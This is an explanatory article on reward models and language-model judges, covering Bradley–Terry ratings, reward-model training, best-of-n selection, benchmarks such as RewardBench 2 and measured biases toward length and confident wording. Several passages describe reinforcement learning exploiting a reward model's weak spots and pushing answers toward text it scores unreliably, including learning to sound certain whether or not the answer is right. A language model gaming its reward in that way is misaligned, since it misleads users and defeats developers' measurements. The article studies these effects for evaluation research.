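# Reward models and language models as judges, and the reliability of side-by-side model comparison

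## How model answers came to be graded by other models

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. The user's text is the prompt, and the model's response is the answer. Developers constantly grade answers to compare each new version of a model with the last one and with its competitors, and because training requires information about which answers were good. Until about 2023, people did most of this grading, except where a simple script could do it. Other language models now do much of it. A model that grades answers, whatever its design, is called a judge.

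A script can grade answers when the question has an answer key. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that became a standard test of language models, the script compares the chosen letter with the right one. Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Two good travel posts about Hawaii, for example, may hardly share a sentence, so older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the wording an answer shares with a reference text, fail on such prompts.

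An invented example shows the difficulty of grading answers. The prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Answer A is short: "Sunlight is a mix of all the colours. Air scatters the blue part far more than the red, so blue light reaches your eyes from every direction." Answer B is longer and friendlier: "Great question! Sunlight is secretly a rainbow. When it hits the air, the blue part bounces around the most, so the whole sky glows blue. The sea helps too, by shining its own blue back up, which is why the sky is bluest at the beach!" B's claim about the sea is false, so a physics teacher would probably choose A, but many ten-year-olds would choose B, and so might an adult who reads quickly.

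A verdict on these two answers can come from a person, a reward model or a prompted judge. A reward model is trained on many past preferences between answers. It scores one answer to a prompt at a time, and the score should be higher for the kind of answer people chose. A prompted judge is a general language model, the same sort of system that writes answers, with grading instructions in ordinary words ("Decide which of these two explanations suits a child better, and give your reasons"). Researchers usually call the use of a prompted judge LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model.

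### Scoring one answer, or choosing between two

A judge can grade answers pointwise or pairwise. In pointwise grading, the judge scores each answer separately, for example giving A 7 out of 10 and B 8. In pairwise grading, the judge sees both answers side by side and picks the better one, often with the option of declaring a tie. People and prompted language models can do either. A reward model is pointwise by construction, but its scores can still be used to choose between two answers by taking the one with the higher score.

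Pairwise grading takes much more work as the number of models grows. Ten models make 45 possible pairs and fifty make 1,225, whereas pointwise grading needs only one pass over each model's answers. But a pointwise score may miss a small difference that a direct comparison would catch, and scores tend to shift when the judge changes. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give another reason to use comparisons with human graders. Their public voting site asks visitors only which answer is better because thousands of strangers will not apply the same scoring rubric, but each of them can compare two texts.

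Later evidence from the same site supports them. Besides choosing a winner or a tie, voters can mark both answers as bad, which is an absolute judgment. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. Voters had become harder to please, but their choices between two answers had hardly changed. A score of 7 from one year is therefore hard to compare with a 7 from the next, even when a human gave both.

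Pairwise choices lose information too, since a narrow win and a wide one are recorded the same way. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models grade 29 pairs of good answers, both by scoring each answer and by picking the better one. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Overall, the scores showed no statistically significant difference between the answers, but the same judges still picked winners in pairwise mode.

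### From video clips to chatbots

Learning a grader from human choices predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as doing a backflip. They showed a person two clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. They trained a neural network to predict these choices, then trained the program on the network's predictions instead of a hand-written reward. The backflip took about an hour of human time, and across all the tasks people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. The researchers asked for choices rather than scores because people found choices easier to give in some domains, and choices were just as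 useful for training the network.

Language-model developers applied the same method. They replaced the two clips with two answers to one prompt, and the network that predicted the choices became the reward model. This made chatbots much more pleasant to use, but developers' existing tests barely measured the improvement.

In May 2023 the research organisation LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena to close that gap with human votes. The launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), invited anyone to type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Such votes are slow to collect, and a developer may want a result the same afternoon. So in June Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could stand in for the voters (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023). They wrote MT-Bench, a set of eighty open-ended questions, each with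 a follow-up, in eight categories from roleplay to mathematics. Six models answered them. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 compared the same answers twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

On the opening questions, GPT-4 and a human picked the same winner 85% of the time, and two humans did so 81% of the time. People remembered that a strong model agrees with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another, and this finding quickly made prompted judging respectable. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed a GPT-4 grade for each model next to its rating from human votes and its MMLU result.

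The figure is less impressive than it sounds because it excludes every comparison in which either side called a tie, which removed more than a third of the votes (859 of 1,343 remained). With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random picking. Agreement also depended on how closely matched the models were, rising from about 70% for close matches to nearly 100% for mismatches. The six models ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training in conversation. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five later judges under nine grading procedures, and the best combination agreed with human labels 71.0% of the time. That test counted ties as a verdict, so its result is most comparable to the 66% from 2023.

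Zheng and colleagues also gave a small model, LLaMA-7B, extra training on about 3,000 conversations that users had shared. Its MMLU score rose from 35.2 to 37.3, while GPT-4's grade for its open-ended answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten. MMLU may not measure what makes a chatbot useful, or GPT-4 may have given higher grades for a conversational manner. Zheng and colleagues themselves said that a few thousand conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 grades more highly. Both explanations could be true, and an agreement rate alone cannot show how much each contributed.

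Researchers quickly adopted the method anyway. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of papers prompted a language model to act as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking the model's judgments against human ones.

### The formula behind ratings and reward models

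Pairwise choices become numbers through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor one score, $s$, and assumes that the difference between two scores fixes the odds of winning:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ beats }B)}{P(B\text{ beats }A)} = s_A - s_B$$

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. Solving for the probability gives

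$$P(A\text{ beats }B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Leaderboards usually print these scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where the Elo rating system sets 400 points equal to odds of ten to one:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

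Here $R$ is the rating, and one unit of $s$ equals about 174 rating points. A model with a 50-point lead has odds of winning of $10^{50/400} = 10^{0.125}$, or about 1.33 to 1, so its chance of winning is 1.33 / 2.33, which is 57%. A 100-point lead gives odds of 1.78 to 1 and a chance of 64%.

| Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
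| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

These leads are smaller than they look in a ranking. In the December update of LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS called the difference significant, and users had been complaining for months that GPT-4 had got worse. By the formula, a 49-point gap means the March version would win 57 of every 100 contests between the two, counting a tie as half a win for each.

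That same update moved the Arena from Elo's method, which adjusts ratings after every game, to a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes at once. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, has kept Bradley–Terry at the core of its ranking code. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that averaging each model's win rate, though simpler, treats a win over a weak opponent like a win over a strong one. Bradley–Terry corrects for this, but it assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C.

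Reward models also use the Bradley-Terry equation. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes leaderboards, where each player is a language model with many recorded games, from reward modelling, where each player is a prompt paired with one answer and may never have been compared with another. Christiano and colleagues had already used the equation in this second way for their video clips. If a reward model gives answer A about the sky a 1.0 and answer B a 1.5, the difference of 0.5 predicts that a person would choose B about 62% of the time. That difference doesn't predict which answer a person would choose for a different prompt, such as one about the sea.

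### Repeatable, agreeable, correct

People who call a judge reliable may mean that it gives the same verdict when it grades the same answers again, that its verdicts match those of people, or that its verdicts are right. A judge can easily meet some of these standards and not others. For example, it could choose answer B about the sky in all of a hundred trials, and most readers could choose B too, even though B contains a falsehood.

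Consistency across repeated runs is the easiest kind of reliability to test. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so a judge can reach a different verdict on a second run. Yagubyan ran each pairwise comparison fifty times, and on average 13.6% of the runs went against the judge's majority verdict. The median question had a much lower rate, 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but on a few questions the verdicts split almost evenly. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers and shuffled their order between runs, so some of the disagreement may come from the order in which the answers appeared.

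A model judge can score consistently and still disagree with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by having each score 300 answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at 0.28 and 0.34, where 1 would be perfect, and LLaMA scored 23 points too high on average. The nine raters correlated with each other at 0.97, which is unusually close for ratings of this kind, so disagreement among them explains little of the models' low correlations.

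The problem persists with bigger models. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to grade legal reasoning about human-rights cases. The three judges agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did, yet even the best judge, GPT-5.5, had a correlation of only 0.33 with the human ranking. Agreement with humans depends heavily on what the judge has to decide. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specifications, judges and human reviewers marked whether an answer met each criterion on a list. A single model verdict matched a human's 89.9% of the time, and the two humans matched each other 89.6% of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance, which statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for.

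Testing whether a judge can recognize correct answers requires questions whose answers can be established independently of anyone's preference. Mathematics, code and factual questions have such answers, though a travel post may have none beyond the facts in it. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on difficult pairs of answers to questions of this kind. A judge built on GPT-4o, a leading model of that year, scored 57%, when guessing would score 50%. Zheng and colleagues had found the same weakness in their 2023 paper, which made the case for prompted judging. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions. At least one of those was an elementary problem that GPT-4 could solve on its own, but it repeated the mistake when shown the wrong solution. The failures fell to 3 in 20 when GPT-4 first wrote its own solution and then used it as a reference for grading.

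## How a reward model scores candidate answers

A reward model begins as an ordinary language model and keeps almost all of it. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which depends on that token and everything before it. The last layer turns the newest hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers take that layer off and attach a far smaller one, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The output is a single number, or scalar:

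$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $h$ the hidden state and $w$ the list of weights. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often use the hidden state at the special token that marks the end of the text. By that point the network has processed the whole prompt and answer. The reward model computes the score in one pass through the network, without generating any text. The network can be fairly small. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range from 350 million parameters (learned numbers) to about 70 billion.

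The new layer starts with no information about quality, but the hidden states already contain what the language model learned earlier. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models for *RewardBench 2* and found that the strengths of the starting model carry over. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model that is good at mathematics, picked the right solution to a maths problem up to 71.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for one built on a Llama model ten times the size.

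### Learning from pairs

The training data are prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. People make some of these choices, but other language models make many of them. In one of the two public collections that Malik and colleagues used, GPT-4o chose the preferred answer for each of about 270,000 pairs.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained on far more data, using 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Human annotators checked a small part of the pool with help from search engines and other models. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and an automatic filter handled the rest. A reward model trained this way learns the mistakes of prompted judges as well as those of people.

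Training also needs a measure of how wrong the current scores are, called the loss. For one pair it is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is again the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a score difference into a probability of winning. The loss is therefore small when the reward model gives a high probability to the annotator's choice.

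Suppose an annotator preferred answer A, the accurate explanation of the blue sky, to answer B, and the reward model currently scores them 2.1 and 0.7. The difference is 1.4, so the predicted probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^−1.4), or about 0.80. The loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. Other scores for the same pair would give these results:

| Score of preferred answer | Score of rejected answer | Difference | Predicted probability | Loss |
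|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 | −1.4 | 0.20 | 1.62 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 4.7 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

After each batch of pairs, the training program changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, which pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The strength of the push equals the probability that the reward model gave to the wrong outcome. It is 0.20 when the preferred answer scores 2.1 and the rejected answer scores 0.7, and 0.80 when those scores are swapped, so the push is stronger on pairs the model ranks incorrectly.

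The size of the difference between two answers' scores reflects how far people agree. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the difference is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. A wider difference would increase the loss on the 20 dissenting votes by more than it reduced the loss on the other 80. So a difference of 1.4 means that about four people in five should choose A. They might do so because B contains a serious error, or because it contains a trivial one that nearly everybody notices.

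A difference near zero is harder to interpret. Annotators may find the answers about equally good, or they may be evenly split, with strong preferences on each side. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object to single scores for this reason, and cite a well-known Anthropic dataset on which annotators agreed only about 63% of the time. They replaced the scalar layer with one that produces a distribution of possible scores. When they compared these distributions with repeated human annotations, the distributions tended to have more peaks where people disagreed more.

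### What a score means by itself

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it at 0.22. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, in a reward model, the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. Training therefore doesn't determine whether a good explanation of the sky should score 2 or 102, or whether it should score higher than a good travel post about Hawaii.

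This means a score of 2.1 can't be used as a pass mark. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) compared several kinds of judge on six benchmarks, but left the reward model out of the one that tests whether a single answer contains a hallucination, because a model trained on preferences has no calibrated way to give a yes or no about one answer.

Average scores can also mislead when chatbots answer different mixes of prompts. For example, a reward model might score answers to coding prompts around 5 and answers to medical prompts around −1. If chatbot C gets 5.2 on coding and −0.8 on medicine, and chatbot D gets 5.0 and −1.0, C is slightly better at both. But if C's users ask three medical questions for every coding question, and D's users do the reverse, C averages 0.7 and D averages 3.5, because more of D's prompts are of the kind that gets higher scores.

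If both chatbots answer the same prompts, the arbitrary amounts cancel and the difference between the averages is meaningful, but it isn't a win rate. Suppose C loses to D by 0.2 on nine prompts and wins by 3.0 on the tenth. C's average is higher by 0.12, but D scores higher on 90% of the prompts. Converting each difference into a probability and averaging those gives C a predicted win rate of 50%. Anyone who publishes an average reward should say whether the comparison is meant to measure the average difference in reward, the share of prompts won, or the predicted win rate.

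Scores from different reward models are even less comparable because each model has its own range. To compare how their reward models rated eight chatbots' answers to 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues discarded the scores and kept only the order of the eight answers to each prompt.

Training on pairs of answers to different prompts could fix part of the problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes that the theory doesn't require both answers in a pair to respond to the same prompt. An annotator could judge whether A explains the sky better than some other answer describes Hawaii. Such pairs would make scores comparable across prompts. The paper also argues that they can be easier to label correctly, because answers to different prompts tend to be further apart in quality. The standard practice is still to use one prompt per pair.

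### Best-of-n selection

One popular use of a reward model needs only differences within a prompt. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the software keeps the answer with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i}\; r(x, y_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

If a reward model scores four explanations of the sky 0.7, 2.1, 1.6 and −0.3, the user sees the second. Developers use this method to get better answers from an existing language model without changing it, though the model must write n answers for each one shown. They also use it to collect good answers for training the next model.

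Selection can't produce an answer better than the best of the n. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, tested judges on fixed sets of ten answers written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a perfect judge would have reached 97.9%, and their prompted judge reached 97.7% with no special help, so better judging could add only 0.2 percentage points. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, every judge scored far below what a perfect judge would have reached.

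A larger n also gives the reward model more chances to make errors. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a feature that the reward model badly overrates. The chance that at least one such answer appears is about 4% among four answers but 63% among a hundred, where it will probably be selected. So an error too rare to matter in an ordinary accuracy test can decide many of the selections.

### Reward models that write before they score

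A scalar reward model gives no reasons. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write and uses it to critique the answers before giving a score or a choice, which software then extracts from the text. Papers use the term "generative reward model" loosely. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) distinguishes prompted judges, which are general language models given grading instructions, from models with extra training in writing judgments, but calls both generative reward models. The difference matters when comparing results, because the extra training doesn't always help.

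A judge that writes out its assessment can follow a checklist, work through a calculation or compare an answer with a reference. It can also judge the same pair several times and take a majority vote, whereas a scalar reward model would return the same number each time. Voting can add little for the extra computation. Liu and colleagues report one case in which voting 32 times raised the score of J1-Llama-70B, a generative model, from 72.9% to 73.7% on a test of correctness.

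Scalar models are fast, and because they read one answer at a time, the order of the answers hardly affects their decisions. When Nandakishore changed the order of the answers, the decision changed for 0.2% of items with a scalar reward model and 22% with a prompted 8-billion-parameter model. *LegalRewardBench* addresses this order effect by running its generative judges on each pair in both orders, which doubles the work. Scalar scores are also finer-grained than ratings from 1 to 10. When Malik and colleagues asked general models for such ratings, the models often gave several of the four candidates the same one.

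A written critique doesn't guarantee a sound judgment. A generative reward model can reach the right verdict after a poor critique, and training that rewards only the verdict will reinforce the poor critique along with it. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore supervises the evaluation process as well as the verdict.

### Testing a reward model on known answers

The usual test gives a reward model pairs of answers, one known to be better, and counts how often the better answer gets the higher score. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Many of its worse answers have a small but checkable fault, such as a bug in a program or a factual error.

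Reward models soon scored above 90% on RewardBench, and the scores stopped being informative. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that moving from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench brought no consistent improvement on seven newer benchmarks. Sixteen of the top twenty models shared a base model or used very similar training data, so the leaderboard was partly ranking near-copies of the same approach.

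*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by covering 49 kinds of real request, with more than 18,000 pairs, and by adding a best-of-n test in which the best answer has to outscore every other answer in a list. On helpfulness, GPT-4o was right on 81.5% of pairs but only 63.9% of lists. The list results also correlated more closely than the pair results with a reward model's performance in actual best-of-n selection.

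GPT-4o came first overall on RMB, but its rank may be inflated because an earlier GPT-4 model produced the scores that decided which answers counted as better. When three people checked 200 sampled pairs, they agreed with the resulting labels 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness.

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, also uses lists of answers. In five of its six domains, the reward model must give its highest score to the one right answer among four, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had typed to chatbots. The team checked the prompts against twenty common tests of language models and found no overlap. Researchers often use those tests to measure whether a reward model was useful, so shared prompts could make a benchmark look more predictive than it is.

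| Domain | Prompts | What the right answer does | How the team settled which answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the correct result | Majority vote of models, then a manual check of every item |
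| Safety | 450 | Declines a request, fully or in part, where it should | GPT-4o applied written rubrics; people checked half |
| Focus | 495 | Responds to the prompt the user gave | Wrong answers came from altered prompts; no check of each item |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | Manual check |

Ties works differently from the other five domains. The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer, with little difference among the seven. The scoring rewards a larger gap between right and wrong answers than between the right answers themselves, as when red scores 3.0, green 2.6 and grey 1.0. The final result is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus.

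Some of the labels have the same weakness as those in RMB. The factuality labels came from two prompted judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which they disagreed. This removes many bad labels, but it also removes hard cases and keeps any errors the two models share. Each safety item compares one full or partial refusal with three answers that comply, so a reward model that always scored refusals higher would do well on these items.

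Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. For example, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a large scalar model, fell from 95.1 to 76.5. Much of a drop like that can come from the format, because the judge has to rate the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. Nandakishore's results separate the effect of the format from that of harder material, since they include RewardBench 2 in its usual form and split into pairs, with Ties left out of both. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model got 97.6% on the first RewardBench, 95.0% on the new pairs and 87.6% on the new sets of four. Qwen3-32B, a prompted judge, got 86.8%, 82.7% and 73.2%. In both cases, scores fell a few points with the harder material and more than twice as much with the change from two answers to four.

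In mid-2025 the top score on RewardBench 2 was 77.2, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a judge, with a scalar model half a point behind. Published scores have since risen to about 86. Liu and colleagues reached 86.5 with an 8-billion-parameter scalar model trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Chen, Jiang and colleagues got 81.1 from Qwen3.5-27B with plain grading instructions, 85.0 when it could use a library of rubrics, checklists and tools, and 86.0 when it also had reference material for individual items. In the same comparison, two generative reward models with 32 billion parameters scored only 71.0 and 70.1, well below the small scalar models. None of these later comparisons included the strongest commercial models of 2026, which might do better.

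Training data seem to explain much of the progress. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), an ordinary reward model built on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, scored 22.4, which is no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues' model of the same size and family scored 61.3.

A reward model that scores well on RewardBench 2 can still do poorly at other kinds of judging. Chen, Jiang and colleagues also report results from IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can rank answers by how well they follow detailed instructions. Scores are Kendall correlations, where 1 means the judge's order matches the reference and 0 means the two are unrelated. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama-based scalar model beat plain Qwen3.5-27B by three points on RewardBench 2, but on IF-RewardBench it averaged 0.13 and Qwen averaged 0.41. For prompts with many explicit requirements,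 a general model that can check them one at a time looks like the better choice.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 predicts how useful a reward model will be. For best-of-n selection, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The average quality of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. A high correlation is easier to get when reward models range from very poor to very good, as these did, so the result is less useful for choosing between two of the best.

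The results were different for reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with 17 different reward models, using a common algorithm called PPO. Reward models with very low scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced models that were about equally good.

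The reward model's origin mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of the Tulu family, although both descend from the same base model. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores failed to improve the language model at all. A smaller drop appeared when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in the reinforcement learning. A plausible reason is that best-of-n selection only chooses among answers that a fixed model already writes, while reinforcement learning keeps changing the answers and can move them towards text that the reward model scores unreliably. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own language model rather than download that reward model.

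*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, related benchmark results to human votes. Its benchmark has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people on answers from twenty models. The other contains 2,555 prompts whose solutions can be checked, such as maths and coding problems, with 32 answers to each.

The researchers then trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model's scores determined which answers its copy would learn to prefer. The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models did not have to score new answers as the language models changed. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

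The next table lists each trained model's Arena rating and two benchmark results for its reward model, both on the harder prompts. Pair accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with a human vote. Ranking agreement is Spearman's correlation between the reward model's ranking of the twenty chatbots and the human ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Reward model | Pair accuracy | Ranking agreement | Arena rating after training |
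|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

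The untrained Llama model had a rating of 1178. Training with Athene-RM-70B therefore added 38 points, enough for the trained model to win about 55% of contests against the original. The last four reward models in the table brought no improvement, even though one of them has 340 billion parameters.

Pair accuracy was the best predictor of the final rating. For the nine reward models in the table, the correlation with the final rating works out to about 0.71 for pair accuracy and −0.05 for ranking agreement. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the twenty chatbots better than the other eight reward models did, but it had the lowest pair accuracy, and the model trained with it was no better than before. It had also scored 75.8 on RewardBench 2, close to the top of the 2025 table.

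The two measures can differ this much because a ranking averages over many prompts, which cancels random errors. Suppose people prefer chatbot C to chatbot D on 60% of prompts, and a reward model matches the human choice only 57% of the time, with errors unrelated to which chatbot wrote the answer. It will pick C on 0.60 × 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.43, or 51.4%, of the prompts. Over 10,000 prompts, that small lead puts C first more than 99% of the time. But when the same reward model labels training data, it mislabels 43% of the pairs, and the language model learns from every mislabeled pair.

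Conversely, a reward model may get most pairs right but consistently overrate one chatbot's style. Few labels are wrong, but the errors all favor that chatbot, so it ranks too high even when more prompts are added. A developer ranking finished models should therefore look for a judge without such one-sided errors, while a developer training a model needs accuracy on each pair.

Accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings better than accuracy on problems with checkable solutions, partly because Frick and colleagues took both the benchmark votes and the final votes from visitors to the same site. A developer who cared mainly about correct code might find the opposite.

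Frick and colleagues divided the human votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts. A reward model's accuracy in its worst categories correlated more strongly with the final rating (up to 0.80) than its average accuracy did. They suggest that training exploits any area where the reward model is weak, so strength elsewhere can't make up for it. With only nine reward models, however, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.95.

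## What reward models favour besides quality

A reward model might score answer B about the sky above answer A because B suits a ten-year-old better, or because B is longer, opens cheerfully or has exclamation marks. This pair alone isn't enough to tell which, because the answers differ in all of these ways. Researchers therefore build pairs that differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. If the feature changes the scores of equally good answers, the reward model is biased.

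Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a broad set of such tests on five scalar reward models. The four recent ones are an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the research institute AllenAI and three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, based on an 8-billion Llama, an 8-billion Qwen and a 0.6-billion Qwen. The fifth, from 2023, uses an older network called DeBERTa. The questions came from four sets with known answers: GSM8K, MMLU, PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks).

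### Length

The length test used GSM8K's school maths problems. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then lengthened the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing its result. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one just as often after it was lengthened as before.

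| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% on long solutions reflects a preference for length rather than mathematical ability. The four newer models instead lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was long. Fein and colleagues trace this to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for long answers, and the curation apparently overcorrected. Part of the drop may be justified, since a small model that pads a solution can add mistakes.

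The newer models give longer answers lower scores on some sets of prompts, but on RewardBench 2 their scores rose with answer length, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47 (DeBERTa's was 0.61). The direction of a reward model's apparent length bias can therefore depend on the prompts used to test it.

### Hedging, agreement and order

To test how reward models treat hedging, the researchers compared a plain answer ("The answer is 12") with one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Ideally, a reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last.

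None of the five reward models ranked answers in that order. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher 0.7% of the time. A language model trained on these scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

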